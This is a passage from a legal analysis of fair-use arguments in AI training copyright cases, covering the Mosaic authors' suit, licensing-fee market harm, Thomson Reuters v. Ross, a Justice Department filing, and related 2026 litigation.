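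The third objection, about research, is more persuasive. Many researchers and startups depend on free datasets that others assembled from the web. EFF and Chamber of Progress cite a Mozilla study which found that at least 64% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 used data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive holds more than 9.5 petabytes, some of which is bound to infringe someone's copyright. A developer who had to check the origin of every page could not use it. Datasets would also lose all orphan works, whose owners nobody can find.

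This is a serious problem for the rule that EFF and Chamber of Progress attribute to the authors, because that rule covers every copy in a dataset. It is a smaller problem for Alsup's version. Anyone can lawfully visit a public web page, and pirated text that a crawler collects by accident looks more like Google's stolen photographs than like Books3. A judge could accept the use of Common Crawl and still object to a file made up almost entirely of books from a pirate site.

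Even that narrower rule would hurt some researchers. The Pile included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that few university laboratories could afford to buy. Breyer could consider a non-profit purpose under the first factor, but that would not help MosaicML, which gave its models away to attract customers.

EFF and Chamber of Progress add that the defendants had nothing to do with compiling the datasets. That makes MosaicML less culpable than the people who compiled them, but someone who copies an existing copy can still infringe copyright.

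### Whether a lost licence fee is harm

The publishers' argument about fees applies even to books that a developer obtained lawfully. It has four steps.

1. The fourth factor covers potential markets as well as existing ones, including markets that copyright owners would normally develop or license others to develop.
2. AI companies already pay for text, so a market for AI licences exists.
3. If every developer could train without paying, few would buy licences, and that market would shrink or disappear.
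4. Unpaid training therefore harms the value of the copyrighted work.

The usual reply is that counting lost licence fees as harm is circular. An author loses a fee only if the developer owed one, and the developer owed one only if the use was not fair. If lost fees always counted, copyright owners could defeat fair use just by offering a licence. Suppose the lighthouse novelist offers critics a licence to quote 100 words for $50. Every critic who quotes without paying has cost her $50, but her offer should not turn their reviews into infringement.

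Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the claim. Chhabria called it one of two "clear losers" among the market-harm arguments made by the authors suing Meta. *Amicus Brief of IP Law Professors* (2025), filed in the Meta case, also denied that authors are entitled to a market in intermediate copying for a transformative purpose.

The publishers answer that the circularity objection applies only to theoretical markets, and that the licensing market here is real. They cite *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, the photocopying case, in which the appeals court counted fees from markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The precedent helps them because the Copyright Clearance Center was already selling photocopying licences when Texaco copied the articles. The Center now sells licences for AI systems.

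But the argument is still circular even when a real market exists. If some critics paid the novelist's listed prices, critics still would not be obliged to pay. In *Texaco* the court had also found that the copying was mostly not transformative. The publishers themselves praise *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006) as a good example of fair use. In that case, a publisher had reproduced small images of Grateful Dead concert posters in a history of the band after failing to agree on a fee with the posters' owner. The court held that the lost fee was not market harm, because the use was transformative.

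Together, the two cases make the licensing argument depend heavily on the first factor. If Breyer finds training highly transformative, he has good reason to ignore lost fees, even if the publishers can list many deals. If he finds that StoryWriter served largely the same purpose as the novels, he will find it harder to dismiss lost fees for that model.

The publishers also object that Alsup and Chhabria never applied *Campbell*'s test of widespread conduct to licensing. The test makes the potential loss larger because it covers every developer, but it doesn't show that lost licence fees count as market harm.

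### The deals of 2025 and 2026

*AI Litigation v Licensing* (2025), a law journal article, remarks on the "slew of licensing deals" that accompanied the lawsuits after the release of ChatGPT, and describes them as deals between AI companies and media outlets. The publishers' footnotes show the same pattern. These are some of the agreements they cite:

| Date | Parties | Material |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Associated Press and Google | Current news for the Gemini chatbot |
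| May 2025 | The New York Times and Amazon | Journalism |
| June 2025 | JAMA Network and OpenEvidence | Medical journals |
| January 2026 | Sage and Consensus | Academic publishing |
| March 2026 | News Corp and Meta | Journalism, for a reported $150 million |
| August 2026 | Princeton University Press and Cashmere | A university press's books, through a licensing platform |

The list shows that AI companies will pay for text, but it is weaker evidence of a market for training on novels. A chatbot that answers questions about today's news needs a steady supply of new articles, which it can't get from an old dataset. Other agreements the publishers cite are for AI search. The closest match to the Mosaic case may be Microsoft's November 2024 agreement with HarperCollins, a general book publisher. Bloomberg described the agreement as an "AI-learning deal".

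The publishers also quote a market research estimate of $7.47 billion for what they call the AI training market for licensing. The research's title shows that it covers text, image, video and audio datasets for industries including car-making and healthcare. The market for labelled pictures of road signs, for example, has little to do with what a novelist could charge, so the figure is almost no use for estimating the value of book licences.

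Timing is another difficulty, because the earliest individual agreement in the publishers' footnotes dates from May 2024, a year after MosaicML released MPT-7B. But the statute refers to a potential market, so the authors can use later deals to show how the market was developing. Alsup's account of Anthropic helps them. In spring 2024 the company sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse, although Alsup thought it might have reached agreements if it had continued talking.

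Citing Sag, EFF and Chamber of Progress reply that licensing can't work at the scale of the internet because too few owners control large enough collections. That argument is convincing for billions of web pages, but books are easier to license, since most have an identifiable publisher and some publishers control thousands of titles.

Each side also claims to be protecting small companies. EFF and Chamber of Progress say that only a few rich developers could afford all the necessary licences. The publishers say that without licensing, only large firms could build big enough datasets. MosaicML's history supports EFF and Chamber of Progress, because free datasets let a small startup train a competitive model. The publishers cite the recent $188 billion valuation of Databricks, which owns MosaicML, but that shows what Databricks could pay in 2026, not what the startup could have paid in the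 spring of 2023.

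## September to December 2026: other courts move and the Mosaic hearing is postponed

A month after CCIA, NetChoice and A.I. Progress filed their brief, a federal appeals court ruled against an AI developer on fair use. By then the US government had sided with developers in a different case. Two other judges have been considering summary judgment motions about AI training. None of this binds Breyer, but some of it bears directly on the groups' arguments.

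### How Ross trained on Westlaw

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database that lawyers pay to search. Anyone may copy a court's opinion, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short summaries of points of law that link to the relevant passages. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a competing tool that answered questions in plain language. It asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

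Ross then bought training data from a contractor, LegalEase, whose staff prepared it like this:

1. A lawyer found a headnote on Westlaw. An invented one might read: "A lighthouse owner must warn ships of a known fault in the lamp."
2. The lawyer turned it into a question: "Must a lighthouse owner warn ships of a known fault in the lamp?"
3. The lawyer added four to six passages from court opinions and labelled each one great, good, topical or irrelevant. The great passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
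4. Ross converted about 25,000 of these memos into numerical data and trained its program to recognise which passages answered which questions.

The finished tool searched about ten million court opinions and returned passages from them. It never showed users a headnote. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

### The 2025 trial court ruling

Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the Delaware trial court, decided in 2023 that a jury should consider Ross's fair use defence. Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, reversed that decision and ruled that the copying was not fair use. He compared 2,830 headnotes one by one with the memo questions and the court opinions, and found that Ross had infringed 2,243 of them. He no longer thought fair use needed a jury, because the remaining disagreement was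 about how to apply the law to undisputed facts. Breyer could take the same view of the MPT models, since the companies have admitted the downloads and the training.

Ross made much the same argument about transformative use that the three groups make for MosaicML. It said it had turned the headnotes into data about the relationships among words, and that the headnotes did not appear in the product. Bibas acknowledged that this made the first factor "much trickier", but he concluded that the use was commercial and not transformative, because Westlaw used headnotes to help people find law and Ross used them to build a competing tool for the same purpose.

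If Breyer follows that method, he has to go beyond the groups' description of training as statistical analysis and ask what MosaicML wanted the statistics for. That would make StoryWriter harder to defend than the general MPT models.

Bibas also declined to apply *Sega*, *Connectix* and *Google v. Oracle*, three of the groups' main precedents. He reasoned that those cases were about computer code, which usually serves a function, and that the defendants had needed to copy it to reach ideas that copyright does not protect. Ross, however, could have written its own questions or paid LegalEase to write them without using Westlaw.

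MosaicML has a better argument from necessity than Ross did. A developer can't learn the patterns of modern fiction without copying some modern fiction, and no startup could commission 200,000 new novels. But MosaicML did not need these plaintiffs' novels in particular, and it might have licensed some. Breyer, unlike Bibas, is in the Ninth Circuit and has to follow *Sega* and *Connectix*, though he could still decide that they do not extend to novels.

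On the other factors, Bibas's reasoning helps each side somewhat.

- He gave Ross the second factor because writing headnotes takes less creativity than writing a novel. The same reasoning would favour the Mosaic authors.
- He gave Ross the third factor because no headnotes reached the public. That would favour MosaicML if its models do not reproduce the plaintiffs' books.
- He gave Thomson Reuters the fourth factor because Ross meant its tool to replace Westlaw, and because the copying could affect a potential market for legal AI training data.

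The fourth-factor ruling weighs against the groups' argument that competition counts as market harm only if the competing product takes protected expression. Ross's tool gave users none of Westlaw's expression, yet Bibas counted its competition with Westlaw as harm.

That doesn't mean he endorsed market dilution. Ross built a single product to replace the one it had copied from, and customers switched directly from one to the other. A reader who buys an AI-written novel isn't switching from Rebecca Makkai's books in the same way.

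Bibas's view of training data also supports the publishers' argument about lost licence fees, which Alsup and Chhabria rejected. He put the burden on Ross to show that no market for training data existed or that its copying would not affect that market. His opinion does not address the objection that the argument is circular. The case is also an odd example of a lost fee, because Thomson Reuters had turned Ross away as a customer.

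### The Third Circuit's decision

At the parties' request, Bibas sent two questions to the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The questions were whether the Westlaw material was original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of the headnotes was fair.

A three-judge panel answered both in Thomson Reuters' favour on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", though Ross had presented it as one about the future of legal AI. On fair use, the panel held that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" by using the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose". The evidence of competition included Ross's advertisements, its prices, its executives' hopes of replacing Westlaw and the firms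 that switched. Thomson Reuters had also used the headnotes to train its own AI search function.

Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative AI, because it only returned passages from existing opinions and created no new expression. Bibas had similarly warned that "only non-generative AI is before me today". So the groups' statement that two courts have considered generative AI training and both found fair use is still literally true. But the brief's omission of *Ross* matters more now that an appeals court has affirmed the decision.

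How far the decision reaches depends on which differences between the two cases a judge considers important.

| | Ross | MosaicML |
|---|---|---|
| Material copied | Short summaries of legal points | Whole books, including novels |
| Attempt to get permission | Asked for a licence and was refused | Did not ask |
| What users receive | Passages from court opinions | New text |
| Plaintiffs' expression in the output | None | Disputed |
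| Competition with the plaintiffs | Direct and advertised | Possible, especially from StoryWriter |

MosaicML's models write new text, which helps the companies on the first fair use factor but may hurt them on the fourth, because the models, unlike a search tool, could write a rival novel.

Copyright owners and advocates of broader access drew opposite lessons from the decision. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) argued that the ruling should concern companies defending generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised both the fair use ruling and the court's handling of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect words when there are very few ways to express an idea. The merger dispute has little bearing on the Mosaic case, since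 there are countless ways to write a novel. Copyright lawyers expected other litigants to test the decision's reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

The decision may not be final. Ross, which is no longer in business, said in early October that it intended to ask the Supreme Court to review it, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). On 7 October it asked for three more weeks, until 3 November, to seek a rehearing by the full Third Circuit, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). It then urged the full court to take the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

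### The US government supports fair use for training

In September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the OpenAI litigation in New York. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 517, lets the department's lawyers represent the government's interests in lawsuits to which it is not a party. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler believes this was the federal government's first direct intervention in a copyright case about AI training. It sets out four main arguments from the filing:

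1. Courts should assess training separately from what a model later writes. If a model reproduces someone's work, the remedy should address that output.
2. Training a language model is highly transformative, because the developer uses text to find patterns and predictive signals instead of offering it to readers.
3. A developer's commercial motive should count for less when the use is transformative and does not expose protected expression to the public.
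4. General competition from AI-written works is not market harm, even within the same genre. A copyright owner has to show substantial similarity, substitution for protected expression, or damage to a recognised market for derivative works.

The second and fourth arguments resemble the last two in the groups' brief. The government also warned that compulsory licensing could slow American AI development, help foreign competitors and leave the market to companies rich enough to pay. A judge can consider the public benefits of copying under *Google v. Oracle*, but concern about foreign competition doesn't help the judge decide whether StoryWriter has the same purpose as a novel.

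The statement is not binding, even on the judge in New York, and Breyer can treat it much as he would an amicus brief.

It also conflicts with the Copyright Office's May 2025 report, so the companies and the authors can each cite a different part of the federal government. According to Lowenstein Sandler's summary of the report, fair use depends heavily on the facts and is unlikely to cover copying from pirate sources to generate unrestricted competing content, especially where licences are reasonably available. The Trump administration tried to remove the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, shortly after the report appeared. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court left in place an order allowing her to stay while the litigation continues.

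Even if Breyer adopted all four of the government's arguments, they would not settle the claim about MosaicML's downloads. The filing treats acquiring training material as a separate issue from training on it, and Lowenstein Sandler cautions that claims over pirated sources, which are the core of the authors' motion, may survive.

Ross tried to use the statement before the Third Circuit ruled. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The panel's decision later that month is a weak test of the government's position, because that position was about large language models and Ross had built a search tool.

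### Judge Lee's questions about song lyrics

Judge Eumi Lee held a summary judgment hearing on 30 October in *Concord v. Anthropic*, the case in which the groups filed their April brief. She called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she had an "overarching concern" that she could not get clear answers about the categories of AI output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

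The categories matter because Claude could use what it learned from lyrics in several ways. It might reproduce the full words of a famous song, write a new song that includes a few lines from an existing one, or write a song that copies nothing. The first two outputs may infringe copyright themselves. The third can hurt the publishers only through competition, which the groups say does not count. A judge who doesn't know how often each happens will find it hard to assess market harm.

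The groups would prefer judges to decide whether training is lawful without examining those details. Lee's frustration suggests that at least one judge on Breyer's court finds the two issues hard to separate. It doesn't show how she will rule, since judges often press the side they expect to win.

Breyer may have even less information about output. Anthropic runs Claude as a service and can examine records of its use, but MosaicML released its models' weights, so it probably has no record of most of what people have written with them. Both sides in the Mosaic case will have to rely on experts' tests or on books traceable to an MPT model.

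If Lee rejected the arguments in the groups' April brief, the Mosaic authors could quote her reasons to Breyer almost unchanged. The cases differ because Concord's involves lyrics, which are short enough for a model to memorise whole, while the Mosaic authors write full-length books.

### The OpenAI litigation in New York

The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft include one that the Authors Guild helped bring in September 2023 and another that The New York Times filed that December. In April 2025, a dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The parties filed for summary judgment on 4 September 2026, eight days after the three groups filed their brief in the Mosaic case.

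Stein allowed all 56 amicus briefs on 6 November. Hendrix identifies many of the people and organisations behind them but does not give a total for each side.

| Position | Some of the amici |
|---|---|
| For the authors and publishers | Association of American Publishers, Copyright Alliance, PEN America, the Writers Guilds, ProPublica, economist Joseph Stiglitz, filmmaker Ken Burns |
| For OpenAI and Microsoft | CCIA, NetChoice, TechNet, EFF, Authors Alliance, American Library Association, Midjourney, writer Kevin Kelly |
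| For neither side | Wikimedia Foundation, law professors Pamela Samuelson and Matthew Sag, investor Michael Moritz |

CCIA and NetChoice filed a joint brief with TechNet, another technology industry group. Hendrix does not list A.I. Progress among the amici. Two of its members, OpenAI and Microsoft, are the defendants, but that alone would not explain its absence, since it supported another member, Anthropic, in April.

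Support for the defendants extended beyond technology companies to libraries and Authors Alliance, partly because researchers and readers also depend on fair use. The Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation said they were not advocating any outcome, but their argument that AI training licences are workable helps the plaintiffs. The actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh joined their brief.

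Stein must follow the Google Books decision and *Texaco*, the photocopying case, but not *Sega* and *Connectix*, which bind Breyer. The groups' argument about intermediate copying therefore has a better chance in California, and the publishers' argument about licensing has a better chance in New York. If the two judges reach different results, the difference might come partly from their circuits' precedents and partly from the evidence about each company's models.

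### The Mosaic hearing

On 15 October, Breyer's clerk moved the Mosaic hearing from 30 October to 18 December at 10 a.m., without giving a reason. The hearing will be entirely by video, and the public can watch. PayAuthors reports that lawyers who want to argue must send their names to the court by 3 p.m. on 14 December. As of 4 December, ChatGPT Is Eating the World listed no Mosaic posts newer than the postponement.

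The seven-week delay gives Breyer more time to consider *Ross*. The groups wrote their brief a month before the Third Circuit ruled, so it does not address that decision. Breyer's court lets parties submit relevant new rulings before a hearing, but without further argument. At the hearing, he can ask the lawyers whether MosaicML's use of novels resembles Ross's use of headnotes.

Breyer has not ruled on any of the nine amicus requests, so the groups' brief is still only a proposed filing. If he refuses their request, it would not count as an amicus brief, but the companies could still make the same arguments themselves.

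Breyer does not have to announce a decision at the hearing. He has not set a trial date for any claims that remain after he rules.
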